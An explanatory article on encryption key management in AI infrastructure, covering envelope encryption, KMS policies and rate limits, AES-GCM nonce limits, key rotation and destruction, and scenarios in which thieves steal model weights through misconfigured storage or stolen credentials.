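# Encryption key management in AI infrastructure

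## What encryption keys protect in an AI system

Encryption key management is the work of creating, storing, using, replacing and destroying encryption keys, which are the secret numbers used to turn readable data into ciphertext and back. AI companies and the cloud providers that host them encrypt training data, trained models, and records of users' prompts and the models' answers. An outsider can learn almost nothing from strong ciphertext without the key, so the safety of the data depends mostly on who can use the keys. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of the US government's general guidance, covers a key's life from creation through storage, backup and replacement to revocation and destruction. AI companies also have an unusual asset to protect, a trained model, which may have cost a great deal to produce and which their servers must hold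 in readable form for as long as they answer requests.

### Keys and credentials

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. AES, the standard symmetric cipher, takes keys of up to 256 bits and runs fast enough to encrypt terabytes, which makes it the usual choice for stored files. The drawback of symmetric encryption is that the sender and receiver must already share the key.

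Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt data that only the other, private key can decrypt. Digital signatures use similar pairs. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Public-key operations are slow, so two computers generally use them to agree on a fresh symmetric key, then encrypt the data with that key. Web browsers do this through a protocol called TLS whenever they open a secure connection.

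Encryption alone hides data without protecting it from changes. In some common modes of AES, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, without learning the key. In a file of model weights, that bit could be the sign of a number. Authenticated encryption prevents this by also computing a short tag from the key and the ciphertext. Decryption fails if anyone has altered either the ciphertext or the tag. The most common version, AES-GCM, can encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one message, so the owner of a large model has to encrypt its weights in pieces.

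Developers also use the word "key" for API keys, which don't encrypt anything. An API key is a credential, like a password or an access token, that a program presents to an online service to prove whose account it is acting for. If an API key is stolen, the owner can cancel it so that the service stops accepting it, and can check the logs for what the thief did. But someone who steals an encryption key can decrypt any matching ciphertext they have copied, offline and without leaving a log entry, for as long as the copy lasts.

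A key management service (KMS) holds encryption keys and uses them to encrypt or decrypt data for callers whose credentials its policy allows. The keys often sit in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and is designed never to reveal them. A program that relies on a KMS need not store its own long-lived keys. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, says the condition for decrypting then changes from "knowing the key" to "having authorization in the KMS API policy". This removes one way of losing a key, but attackers can instead target the policy and every credential it accepts.

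### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Engineers distinguish three states of data because each needs its own defence. Data at rest is stored on a disk or in the cloud. Data in transit is moving across a network, where TLS protects it until the machine at the other end of the connection decrypts it. Data in use is in a computer's memory and processors while a program works on it, and is normally readable.

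When a storage system decrypts data automatically for every authorised program, encryption at rest protects against theft of the disk but not against an attacker who has taken over one of those programs. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls from the US research organisation RAND, includes encrypting model weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption for stored weights, and restricting access by role. The role restrictions matter because encryption does not stop a caller the system already trusts.

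The main tool for protecting data in use is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the machine's administrators and to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware also disables debugging inside the TEE and can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the code running there. A KMS can require this attestation before it releases a key.

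### Three assets on their way through an AI service

The three assets that matter most are the training data, the model weights and the users' inputs and outputs. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. All three assets alternate between encrypted and readable form. They are readable mostly on accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do the arithmetic.

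| Asset | Where it can be ciphertext | Where it is normally readable |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | In storage and backups; on the network to the training machines | On the machines that clean and filter it; in accelerator memory during training |
| Model weights | In saved copies of the model; on the network to the servers that run it | In accelerator memory during training, and again for as long as a server has the model loaded |
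| User inputs and outputs | Between the user's device and the provider; in stored conversations | On the user's device; on the provider's servers while the model works on them |

A prompt may be exposed in a server's memory for seconds, while the weights are exposed there for as long as the service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that user data also appears in prompt caches, which save repeated computation, and in documents the system retrieves to help answer a prompt. Weights usually exist unencrypted somewhere before the owner prepares them for deployment, and an insecure backup can expose them even if the main copy is protected.

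### Why the server needs readable data

Inference, which means running a trained model on a new input, consists largely of multiplying the input by the weights, layer after layer. Arithmetic on numbers encrypted with ordinary methods gives meaningless results, so the server decrypts both the input and the weights before it starts.

Fully homomorphic encryption is the exception, because a server can add and multiply numbers it holds only as ciphertext, and the user decrypts the result locally. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, explain why this is slow. CKKS, the encryption scheme that most such systems use, supports only addition, multiplication and shifting the entries within a list. Any other operation in a language model, such as an exponential or a division, has to be replaced with a polynomial built from those operations. A ciphertext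 also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it through a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which a model with dozens of layers needs repeatedly.

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic set aside computing on encrypted data as too immature for AI inference. Progress since then has been fast. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, in 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times cover only reading the prompt, not generating an answer. Lim and colleagues still described fully private text generation as an open challenge. Then, on 30 November 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview that generates text with Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted data. Belfort's chief executive gives its speed as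 about two tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*).

The limits are still severe. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens per second and a limit of 513 tokens for prompt and answer together, with one user served at a time. At that speed, a 385-token answer takes nearly four minutes. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 systems, found that encrypted inference ran roughly ten thousand times slower than ordinary inference. Special hardware will help. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use* reports that Intel's Heracles chip does homomorphic computation about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best general-purpose processors. However, the fastest encrypted language models already run on GPUs,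 so that speedup does not apply to them. Smaller models are closer to everyday use. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents working examples for card-fraud detection and content recommendation, but acknowledges a "nontrivial cost overhead" even for these.

These systems protect the user's data but not the model. In the designs that Lim and colleagues describe, the server multiplies encrypted inputs by unencrypted weights, which a thief on the server could steal. The systems also still require key management. The user keeps the secret key, but the server needs a matching set of evaluation keys, which let it compute on encrypted data without being able to decrypt it. For Bel-0, each set is about 45 gigabytes. To avoid storing many sets, Belfort gave all users of the preview the same secret key and published the seed that generates it. Anyone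 who obtains a preview ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, and Belfort tells users to enter only test data. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and Belfort plans individual keys for later releases.

### Who distrusts whom

For large models in 2026, some machine has to hold readable weights and readable prompts at the same time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three parties with a stake in that machine. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to keep the weights from the other two. The data owner, usually the user or the user's employer, wants the same for inputs and outputs. The service provider, typically a cloud company, owns the hardware and wants to assure both customers that it cannot read their weights or data.

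The roles can overlap or change. A developer that runs its own model in its own data centre is both model owner and service provider. A hospital that adapts an existing model to its own patient records may become the owner of the adapted version. Encryption at rest does not determine which of these parties can read what, because one of them has to run the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a cloud company running the KMS for a model owner could technically bypass the policies and decrypt the weights itself.

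### A stolen bucket

Suppose a company keeps a model with 70 billion parameters in a storage bucket, which is roughly an online folder. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. The company encrypts them with AES-GCM under a 256-bit data key. A key management service (KMS) then encrypts the data key under a master key that stays inside the KMS, and the company stores the encrypted data key in the bucket beside the weights. This arrangement is called envelope encryption. A thief finds a mistake in the bucket's permissions and copies everything.

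Without the key, the thief has 140 gigabytes of what looks like random noise. The thief can estimate roughly how many parameters the model has from the file sizes, and may learn more from the file names. Guessing the data key would take about 10<sup>51</sup> years on average at a billion billion guesses per second. The thief still has reason to keep the copy, which the company cannot get back by fixing the bucket's permissions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who store encrypted weights until they can decrypt them, whether through a later break-in at the KMS, a mathematical advance or a quantum computer.

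If the thief also has a credential that the KMS policy allows to decrypt, perhaps from an engineer's laptop, they can send the encrypted data key to the KMS. The KMS checks the credential against the policy, decrypts the data key with the master key and returns it. The thief can then decrypt all 140 gigabytes on a machine unknown to the company, without obtaining the master key or breaking a cipher. If the company keeps logs, they show the thief's request as one more among the legitimate ones. Cancelling the credential afterwards blocks further requests, but the thief can still use the data key.

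Permission to change a key's policy is effectively permission to decrypt with that key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over an administrator's account on Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights and the name of the key that protects them, and gives the account the right to decrypt with a single policy edit. Requiring an attestation from a TEE would stop a thief who has only the engineer's credential, but not an intruder whose administrator account can delete the requirement.

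A thief who controls the inference server may not need the KMS, because the server has already obtained the data key and decrypted the weights to run the model. On an ordinary machine, a thief with full administrative rights can read the weights from memory. If the loading program left the data key in memory, the thief, who already has the 140 gigabytes of ciphertext, needs to copy out only the 32-byte key. If the program erased the key, the thief can copy out the decrypted weights, which takes about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, or use the server's credential to request the data key again. The thief can also read users' prompts and the model's answers, which were never stored in the bucket, as they pass through the server.

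A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect against an attacker who controls everything else on the machine, which is the attacker Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume. A sound TEE keeps the model weights and the data key out of that attacker's reach, but a bug in the program inside it, or leaving the TEE in debug mode, can expose them.

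## How keys are layered, rotated and destroyed

A data key encrypted the weights of the model in the stolen bucket, and a master key, held in the KMS, encrypted the data key. Cloud storage services commonly use this arrangement. What a thief gains from one stolen key, and what the owner can still do about it, depend on how much data each key covers and how long programs keep decrypted keys in memory.

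### Envelope encryption step by step

Engineers call the data key a DEK (data encryption key) and the master key a KEK (key encryption key). They call encrypting one key with another "wrapping". Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives these steps for storing a file:

1. The program generates a random data key, DEK, on its own machine.
2. It encrypts the file: C = Enc(DEK, data).
3. It sends the DEK to the KMS, which returns W = Wrap(KEK, DEK).
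4. It stores C and W, usually side by side.

The program should then erase the DEK from memory. To read the file, it reverses the steps:

1. It fetches C and W.
2. It sends W to the KMS, which returns DEK = Unwrap(KEK, W).
3. It decrypts the file: data = Dec(DEK, C).

The KMS never receives the file. C and W are both ciphertext, so the owner can keep them in ordinary storage. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept cloud storage with weaker security for encrypted model weights.

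The chain can have more than two layers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes three more layers of keys above the master keys that Google protects in software. A key for each location encrypts the customers' master keys, a key in an internal service called Keystore encrypts the location's key, and a root key protects the Keystore key. Each layer has fewer keys than the one below it, so Google can concentrate its strongest protection on the few at the top.

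### Why the KMS does not encrypt the data itself

A KMS could encrypt a file directly, but only in small pieces. Amazon's KMS accepts at most 4 KB per encryption call. Google limits calls to 64 KiB because it designed its service to handle keys. Encrypting the 140-gigabyte model from the stolen bucket would take about 34 million calls to Amazon's KMS, and a two-terabyte model would take about 488 million.

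Cloud companies also limit how fast a customer can make these calls. AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default of 10,000 symmetric operations per second in most regions and 100,000 in the three with the highest quotas. All the programs in one account and region share the quota, and AWS rejects requests above it. At 10,000 calls per second, encrypting the two-terabyte model would take more than 13 hours, during which nothing else sharing the quota could use the KMS. Every server that loaded the model would need the same number of calls to decrypt it, whereas with envelope encryption each server needs only one.

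GitLab's *Migrate to ActiveRecord Encryption* explains that a local hardware device decrypts data orders of magnitude more slowly than a processor using a key in its own memory. Google's KMS needs no local hardware but charges $0.03 per 10,000 operations, which GitLab considered too expensive for a service of its size.

### Railway's three million variables

Enough small pieces of data can overload a KMS. Railway, which hosts other developers' software, stores their configuration values, including database passwords and API keys. It originally sent every value to Google's KMS for encryption under a single key. Railway's *Upgrading 3 Million Variables to Envelope Encryption* (April 2024) describes the problems this caused and how the company fixed them.

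A typical deployment needed about ten variables, but some needed hundreds. Each call to the KMS took about 20 milliseconds, so decrypting the variables for one deployment could take ten seconds. Bursts of calls could also exceed Google's quota, and then all operations failed for a while. Railway could ask for a higher quota but might not get it, and Google had lowered quotas before without warning.

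Railway's new design uses one data key for each environment (an isolated copy of a project, such as its test or public version). A deployment unwraps that key once and uses it to decrypt all the variables locally. Railway stores the wrapped key beside each encrypted variable, so variables encrypted with the old key remain readable if Railway later gives the environment a new one.

The same format let Railway convert three million variables without taking the service down. When the program found a variable with no wrapped key beside it, it sent the variable to the KMS as before. Railway could therefore move in four steps:

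1. It released the new code, which changed nothing by itself.
2. It created data keys for new environments.
3. It created data keys for all existing environments.
4. It re-encrypted the remaining old variables.

Calls to the KMS fell by a factor of ten, and the slowest decryptions went from about ten seconds to a few milliseconds.

Railway also presented the change as protection against brute-force attacks, since guessing one key would no longer reveal every customer's variables. That benefit is slight, because nobody can guess a 256-bit key. The new design also adds a risk, because data keys now sit in the memory of Railway's servers while in use, whereas under the old design no encryption key ever entered those servers. A separate key for each environment limits what a thief can decrypt with one stolen key.

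### Key scope as a limit on damage

A key's scope is the set of data it can decrypt. Google Cloud recommends generating a new data key every time a program writes data, and advises against using one data key for two users. This is practical because each data key is only 32 bytes and its wrapped copy can be stored with the data.

An AI company can use separate keys for each customer, dataset or model. With separate keys for each customer, or tenant, a leaked key exposes only one customer's conversations. Dataset keys let the company give a data-cleaning team access to one source without giving it access to the rest. With model keys, a server that runs a small public model doesn't need a key that also decrypts an unreleased one. Encrypting parts of a single model with different keys helps less, because every server that runs the whole model needs all of them.

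Each master key should also wrap only a limited set of data keys, because anyone with permission to use it can unwrap all of them. Railway's service needs permission to unwrap the data key of every environment, so an attacker who took over the service could decrypt every customer's variables. Google's default encryption typically uses master keys shared by several customers, but a customer who creates a key in Google's KMS gets one that no other customer uses.

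HashiCorp, which sells the key management software Vault, reports that the AI company Ariso used to keep its keys in environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts. One stolen key would have exposed every client organisation's data. Ariso moved to separate keys for each organisation, user and session. However, Vault derives all of these from a single master key, so the separation depends on Vault not deriving one client's key in response to another client's request.

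Giving each key a narrower scope means more keys to track, more KMS calls and more policies to get right. A key's scope also determines what data the company can later erase by destroying the key. If two customers share a key, destroying it makes both customers' data unreadable.

### The limits of AES-GCM

AES-GCM, the most common encryption method, has its own limits on how much data a program may encrypt under one key. The US standards agency NIST set them in its GCM standard, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007).

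For each message, GCM takes a nonce, a number that the program must use only once with a given key. The nonce is usually 96 bits long. GCM adds a 32-bit counter to it and encrypts the resulting 128-bit block with AES. It then combines the output with the first 128 bits of the message using XOR, an operation that flips a bit of the message wherever the output has a 1. The counter goes up by one for the next 128 bits, and so on. If the counter ran through all its values and started again, two parts of the message would meet the same AES output. GCM also reserves one counter value for the tag that detects tampering. The standard therefore allows 2<sup>32</sup> − 2 blocks per message:

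(2<sup>32</sup> − 2) × 128 bits = 2<sup>39</sup> − 256 bits, or about 68.7 GB.

A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up 2 TB. At most 68.7 GB can be encrypted per piece, so the owner has to split the weights into at least 30 pieces.

Most software uses much smaller pieces, because a program shouldn't act on decrypted data until it has checked the tag, and few programs can hold 68.7 GB while they wait. The AWS Encryption SDK, a library for encrypting data before storing it, splits data into 4 KB frames by default, according to AWS. The 2 TB model becomes about 488 million frames, well under the library's limit of 2<sup>32</sup> (4.3 billion) frames for one derived key.

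Each piece of a split file has its own valid tag, so an attacker who can write to the storage could swap two pieces or replace one with the matching piece from an older version of the model. GCM can prevent this because its tag can also cover information that it doesn't encrypt. If that information includes the model's version, the piece's number and the total number of pieces, a swapped or outdated piece fails the check.

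#### What happens when a nonce repeats

Suppose a program encrypts two messages, P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub>, with the same key and the same nonce. AES then produces the same stream of bits, S, for both. Writing ⊕ for XOR, the ciphertexts are:

C<sub>1</sub> = P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ S and C<sub>2</sub> = P<sub>2</sub> ⊕ S.

Anyone who has both ciphertexts can combine them so that S cancels out:

C<sub>1</sub> ⊕ C<sub>2</sub> = P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ P<sub>2</sub>.

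An attacker who knows one of two messages encrypted with the same key and nonce can work out the other. For example, a company might download a public model, train a private version of it, and encrypt both files this way. A thief who copied the two encrypted files could use the public weights to recover the private ones without learning the key.

Reusing a nonce also undermines the tags. GCM calculates each tag from the ciphertext and a secret number derived from the key, then hides the result with a mask that depends on the nonce. When the nonce repeats, the masks cancel out as S did, leaving an equation that the attacker can probably solve for the secret number. They can then change a ciphertext and compute a valid tag for it. Dworkin considers unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

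#### The limit on random nonces

Many programs choose nonces at random, which makes a repeat unlikely but not impossible. The standard requires the chance of a repeat to stay at or below 2<sup>−32</sup>, about one in four billion, over the whole life of a key. Among n messages there are about n<sup>2</sup>/2 pairs, and two random 96-bit nonces match with probability 2<sup>−96</sup>. For 2<sup>32</sup> messages, the chance of at least one match is therefore about

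2<sup>63</sup> × 2<sup>−96</sup> = 2<sup>−33</sup>,

which is just inside the requirement. Dworkin accordingly sets a maximum of 2<sup>32</sup> encryptions per key with random nonces. A chat service that encrypted 10,000 messages per second under one key would reach the maximum in five days.

Generating nonces with a counter instead of at random avoids accidental repeats. But machines that share a key must never use the same nonce, and a machine that restarts must not reset its counter to zero. The standard addresses this by using one part of the nonce to identify the machine and the rest as its counter.

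Another solution is to change the key before it nears the limit. A program that generates a new data key for each file encrypts only a few times with each key. But the master key is still used to wrap every data key, so it can reach the limit itself. AWS KMS avoids this by deriving a new key for each encryption from the master key and a random 128-bit number, which lets customers go far beyond 2<sup>32</sup> operations.

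NIST is revising the GCM standard. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops had called the limit on random nonces a significant problem. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version, wGCM, with 256-bit blocks and 192-bit nonces, and asks whether 2<sup>64</sup> encryptions per key would be enough. The revision will also drop tags shorter than 96 bits from ordinary GCM. NIST had not yet written a draft when it issued the second call on 1 June 2026, so designs still need to follow the 2007 limits.

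### Replacing and destroying keys after a theft

"Changing the keys" can mean several operations with very different effects. In the table below, a thief has copied C and W and has a stolen credential that the KMS accepts, but hasn't yet unwrapped the data key.

| Operation | What the owner does | What the thief can do with the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Creates a new version of the master key for new data and keeps the old version for reading | Decrypt it, because the old version still works |
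| Re-wrapping | Wraps the same data key under the new version and leaves C unchanged | Decrypt it with the old W, until the owner disables the old version |
| Re-encryption | Encrypts the data again with a new data key | Decrypt the old C, until the owner disables the old version |
| Revocation | Cancels the credential or disables the master key | Nothing, unless they find another credential or the owner re-enables the key |
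| Cryptographic erasure | Destroys every copy of the master key | Nothing, unless they can break the cipher |

None of these operations protects the stolen copy if the thief has already unwrapped the data key.

#### Rotation and re-wrapping

Cloud companies disagree about rotation. Google Cloud recommends rotating master keys regularly and after any suspected incident. AWS advises customers not to rotate keys in its KMS unless a regulation or contract requires it. AWS keeps every old version of a key until the customer deletes the key, and argues that rotation therefore adds no security. AWS also warns that rotation doesn't change the data keys, so it doesn't limit the damage from a leaked data key.

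AWS is right about the most likely thefts. A stolen credential still works after a rotation, because its permission normally covers the whole key rather than one version. Rotation does help if a version of the master key leaks, since the thief can't use that version to unwrap data keys created after the rotation. AWS considers such a leak very unlikely because of how it built its KMS, but a company that runs its own key server may have less reason for confidence.

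Re-wrapping is quick even for a huge model, because only the wrapped data key changes, and it lets the owner retire an old version of the master key without re-encrypting the data. But rotating the master key doesn't always trigger re-wrapping. In Google's cloud, rotating a key makes the Spanner database re-wrap its data keys, while file storage uses the new version only for new files. Existing tables in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, stay on the version they started with by default. A company could rotate one master key that covers all three and still depend on the old version for most of its data.

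#### Re-encryption

Re-encryption is the right response when a data key has leaked but the thief may not have the ciphertext yet. The owner must also delete the old ciphertext, including backups, or the thief can still use the leaked key on it. Re-encryption takes far more work than re-wrapping. In Amazon's file storage, the owner has to read and rewrite every file. For disk volumes and databases, AWS describes making a copy under the new key, testing it, switching the service to it and deleting the original.

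#### Revocation

Revocation works against a thief who still needs the KMS, so its speed matters. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, a disabled key version usually stays usable for up to a minute and in exceptional cases for several hours. Removing a caller's permission takes effect within seconds, so an owner who knows which credential the thief has should start there. This is also less disruptive, because disabling the key stops legitimate programs too. Google Cloud's *Enable and disable key versions* recommends first checking what still depends on the version and re-encrypting that data with another version. During a break-in, the owner may have to skip this step and accept an outage.

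#### Cryptographic erasure

Destroying an encryption key can make data unreadable even in copies the owner can't reach, such as a forgotten backup or a stolen disk, as long as nobody has kept the data key or a decrypted version.

Destroying a master key means destroying every copy of it, and a KMS deliberately makes copies so that customers don't lose their data. Google backs up all its encrypted keys every day to disk and to archival storage. It also delays destruction in case the customer has made a mistake. The delay is 30 days by default. For most keys, customers can choose a delay between 24 hours and 120 days, but only when they create the key. A company that promises to delete training data within a week therefore has to plan for this before it encrypts the data.

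Once the last copy of a key is gone, its owner can't recover the data it encrypted. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, a guide for businesses that hold the master key to their own ChatGPT data, describes data as effectively "shredded" when OpenAI can no longer use the key. If the customer has lost the key permanently, the only remedy is to start a new workspace.

### Keeping data keys in memory

Programs often cache an unwrapped data key in memory to avoid calling the KMS every time they need it. AWS recommends this to customers who exceed their quotas. The longer a key stays in the cache, the fewer calls the program makes.

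Suppose an AI company has 1,000 servers, each using 500 data keys. If the servers ask the KMS to unwrap each key every minute, they make about 8,300 calls per second, close to Amazon's default quota of 10,000. With a five-minute cache they make about 1,700, and with a one-hour cache about 140. Caching matters even more if the company keeps its master keys in a dedicated HSM cluster or outside Amazon's cloud, because AWS then allows only 1,800 calls per second for each key store.

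Caching also keeps a service running when the KMS fails. If cached keys expire at evenly spread times, a one-hour cache loses about a sixth of its keys during a ten-minute outage. A five-minute cache would be empty halfway through. OpenAI says it caches its customers' data keys partly for this resilience, and also to lower costs and speed up responses.

Caching keys slows revocation. A server can keep decrypting with a cached key after the owner has disabled the master key, for up to an hour in OpenAI's case. A long-lived cache also gives an attacker who can read the server's memory more time to find the key. Railway keeps a data key only for one web request or background job, so revocation takes effect almost immediately. However, its deployments fail when the KMS is down.

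Some systems keep the data key while they are using the data. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running server. When the server attaches the disk, Amazon's hardware obtains the data key and keeps it until the server detaches the disk. If the owner disables the master key in the meantime, the server can still read and write everything on the disk, but once it detaches the disk, no server can attach it again while the master key is disabled.

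Once an inference server has decrypted a model's weights into memory, it can answer prompts without a key until it restarts. An owner who wants to stop the model therefore has to shut down the server as well as revoke the key. Because a running server doesn't need the key, the KMS can be kept offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this stricter defence for especially dangerous models. A thief with a stolen credential would then have few chances to use it, but a server that crashed couldn't reload the model until the KMS was back online.

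## Controlling who can use a key

A thief with a stolen credential doesn't need to know an encryption key, because the KMS will use the key for any caller its policy allows. The owner therefore has to control which people and programs can call the KMS and who can change its policy. Barker and Barker's 2025 draft guidance gives nearly the same advice on tracing who has used a key as their 2020 edition, which NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* still lists as current.

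### One decrypt request

Suppose an inference server on Amazon's cloud has just started and needs to decrypt a model's weights. It has fetched the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, W, from storage. It gets the data key in five steps:

1. The server sends W to the KMS in a request signed with its credential. The KMS checks the signature to establish which role the server is using. A role is a named identity with its own permissions, which a person or program can take on temporarily.
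2. The KMS looks for a rule that allows this role to decrypt with this master key, and for any rule that forbids it. It refuses the request if it finds no permission or if it finds a prohibition.
3. The KMS passes W to an HSM over an authenticated connection, and the HSM unwraps W with the master key.
4. The KMS returns the data key to the server over an encrypted connection.
5. AWS records the request in CloudTrail, its log of activity in the customer's account.

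AWS keeps the unencrypted master key only in the HSM's memory, only for as long as the request takes, and never writes it to disk. AWS (2025) says it designed the HSMs so that even its employees can't retrieve an unencrypted key. If a customer asks for a key that works in several regions, AWS copies the key from one HSM to another.

Once the KMS has sent the data key to the caller, no key policy controls what the caller does with it. The log can show that the caller requested the data key, but not whether the caller erased it after use.

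### What an HSM certificate covers

Cloud companies often advertise their HSMs by their level under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware or software that does the encrypting, inside a boundary that its maker defines. Barker and Barker describe four levels:

| Level | Physical protection | How operators prove their authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No requirement |
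| 2 | Seals or locks that show evidence of tampering | By role |
| 3 | A high chance of detecting and responding to physical access; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | By individual identity |
| 4 | A very high chance of detecting any penetration of the case, followed by immediate erasure of unencrypted keys | By at least two of a secret, a physical object and a bodily trait |

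Level 3 also requires the operator to encrypt secret keys that enter or leave the module, send them through a trusted channel or divide them among several people.

AWS's KMS now has Level 3 certification overall. Its earlier certificate was for Level 2 overall, with Level 3 in four categories, including physical security. Customers who needed Level 3 throughout had to rent dedicated HSMs, which are harder to run and usually cost more. *How Safe Are Your Cloud Encryption Keys?* (Bhatt and Dinesh, 2026), an IBM publication, says that most cloud providers rely mainly on Level 3. IBM has submitted the hardware behind one of its own key services for Level 4 certification.

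An HSM's certificate doesn't cover the customer's key policy or the programs that call the KMS. A Level 4 HSM should erase its keys if someone drills into the case, but it will still unwrap a data key for a thief who has stolen a credential that the policy accepts. Many more thieves can trick an engineer into giving up a password than can get near a cloud company's HSMs, so most AI companies would gain more from a stricter key policy than from moving from Level 3 to Level 4.

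### What a key policy allows

AWS attaches a key policy to every master key. When a customer creates an ordinary encryption key through the AWS website, the policy has three main parts, which AWS's *Default key policy* describes:

| Part of the policy | Who gets permission | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account access | The customer's AWS account as a whole | Anything, if the account's own access rules also allow it |
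| Key administrators | People and roles the customer chooses | Change the policy, disable the key or schedule its deletion, but not encrypt or decrypt |
| Key users | People, roles and other accounts the customer chooses | Encrypt, decrypt and create data keys, and let AWS services use the key for them |

A program that creates a key without specifying a policy gets only the first part. That part doesn't itself permit any individual to decrypt, but it lets the account's administrators grant that permission through the account's general access rules. An auditor who reads only the key policy may therefore miss some of the people who can use the key.

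Customers can remove the account-wide permission, but they may then lock themselves out. In AWS's example, a policy names a single user. If the customer deletes that user, nobody in the account can manage the key, and the customer has to ask AWS Support to restore access. This implies that AWS can restore control of a key, even though its employees can't extract the key itself.

The administrators' permissions can also grow without anyone editing the policy. AWS writes many of them as patterns, such as one that covers every operation whose name begins with "Update". If AWS adds an operation that fits a pattern, existing administrators can use it. A customer who wants a fixed set of permissions has to list the operations individually.

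### Narrowing what a caller can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each caller gets only the permissions its job requires. An inference server that loads a finished model needs only to decrypt with one master key, but AWS's standard permissions for key users also let it encrypt, create data keys and re-encrypt, which means decrypting data with one master key and encrypting it with another inside the KMS.

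The permission to re-encrypt is easy to overlook. Suppose a maintenance program can re-encrypt but can't decrypt. A thief with the program's credential could have the KMS re-wrap a model's data key under a master key in the thief's own AWS account. The thief could then unwrap the data key there, without permission to decrypt with the company's master key.

AWS recommends using roles, which supply temporary credentials, instead of long-term credentials. A temporary credential that a thief finds in an old backup or log file has probably expired. Expiry helps much less if the thief uses the credential immediately, because unwrapping a data key takes a single request. A thief who keeps access to the server can also collect each new credential as the server receives it.

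Policies can also attach conditions to a permission. An example in AWS's *Creating a key policy* requires the caller to belong to a particular AWS account. Other conditions can restrict requests to certain internet addresses or to a private network, according to AWS. A thief who steals an engineer's credential then can't use it from their own computer and has to break into the company's network too. AWS warns that network conditions can stop its own services from using the key on the customer's behalf, so a company should test them first. A condition can also require an attestation from a TEE.

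### Rate limits and alerts

A rate limit can slow a thief who needs many keys, but it doesn't protect model weights, since one request can unwrap the data key for a whole model. Suppose a company stores ten million conversations, each with its own data key. At Amazon's default quota of 10,000 requests per second, a thief could unwrap all the keys in about 17 minutes. At ten requests per second, it would take more than 11 days. The company would need to enforce the lower limit itself, for example in a service that passes requests on to the KMS.

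A slow theft gives the company time to respond, but only if somebody notices it. Barker and Barker recommend logging failed attempts to use a key as well as successful ones. A series of refusals may come from someone trying a stolen credential. After a theft, the logs help investigators work out when it could have happened and what data the key protected. Barker and Barker also call for regular audits, partly to check that employees who change jobs lose their old access.

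Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every request to the KMS to decrypt model weights. These requests are fairly easy to check, because a server normally makes one only when it loads a model. The company can compare the KMS log with its record of server starts and investigate any request that doesn't match. A chat service unwraps keys for conversations all day, which makes one extra request much harder to spot.

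Even an immediate alert comes after the KMS has returned the data key. Alerts can be more useful when an intruder must first change a policy, because the company may be able to reverse the change before the intruder decrypts anything. The company should send its logs to a separate account, where an intruder who controls the main account can't delete them.

### An administrator edits the policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of an attack that is hard for these controls to stop. An intruder takes over a cloud administrator's account, then edits the key policy so that they can decrypt the weights. The KMS and the HSM work correctly throughout, because the policy allows the decryption by the time the intruder requests it.

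AWS's *RBAC for Amazon KMS* recommends separating the permissions of key users from those of key administrators. This prevents some accidents and makes misuse more visible, since an administrator who wants to decrypt has to change their own access first. However, AWS warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions the policy doesn't list. They can do this by editing the policy or by creating a grant, which is a permission that AWS stores outside the policy. If access depends on the key's labels, anyone who can change the labels can also change who has access.

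If the key policy keeps the default account-wide permission, an intruder with administrator access to the whole account doesn't need to edit that policy. They can grant themselves permission to use the key in the account's general access rules, and an alert that monitors only the key policy would miss the change.

| Control | Would it stop the intruder? |
|---|---|
| Least privilege for the inference server | No, because the intruder uses the administrator's permissions |
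| Temporary credentials | Only if the stolen credential expires before the intruder uses it |
| Conditions in the key policy | No, because the intruder can delete them |
| Rate limits | No, because one request is enough |
| Alerts | Only if the company reverses the edit before the intruder unwraps the data key |
| Separate administrators for storage and keys | Yes, if neither can take over the other's permissions |
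| A company-wide ban on changing access to the key | Yes, if it covers every way to gain access and the intruder can't lift it |
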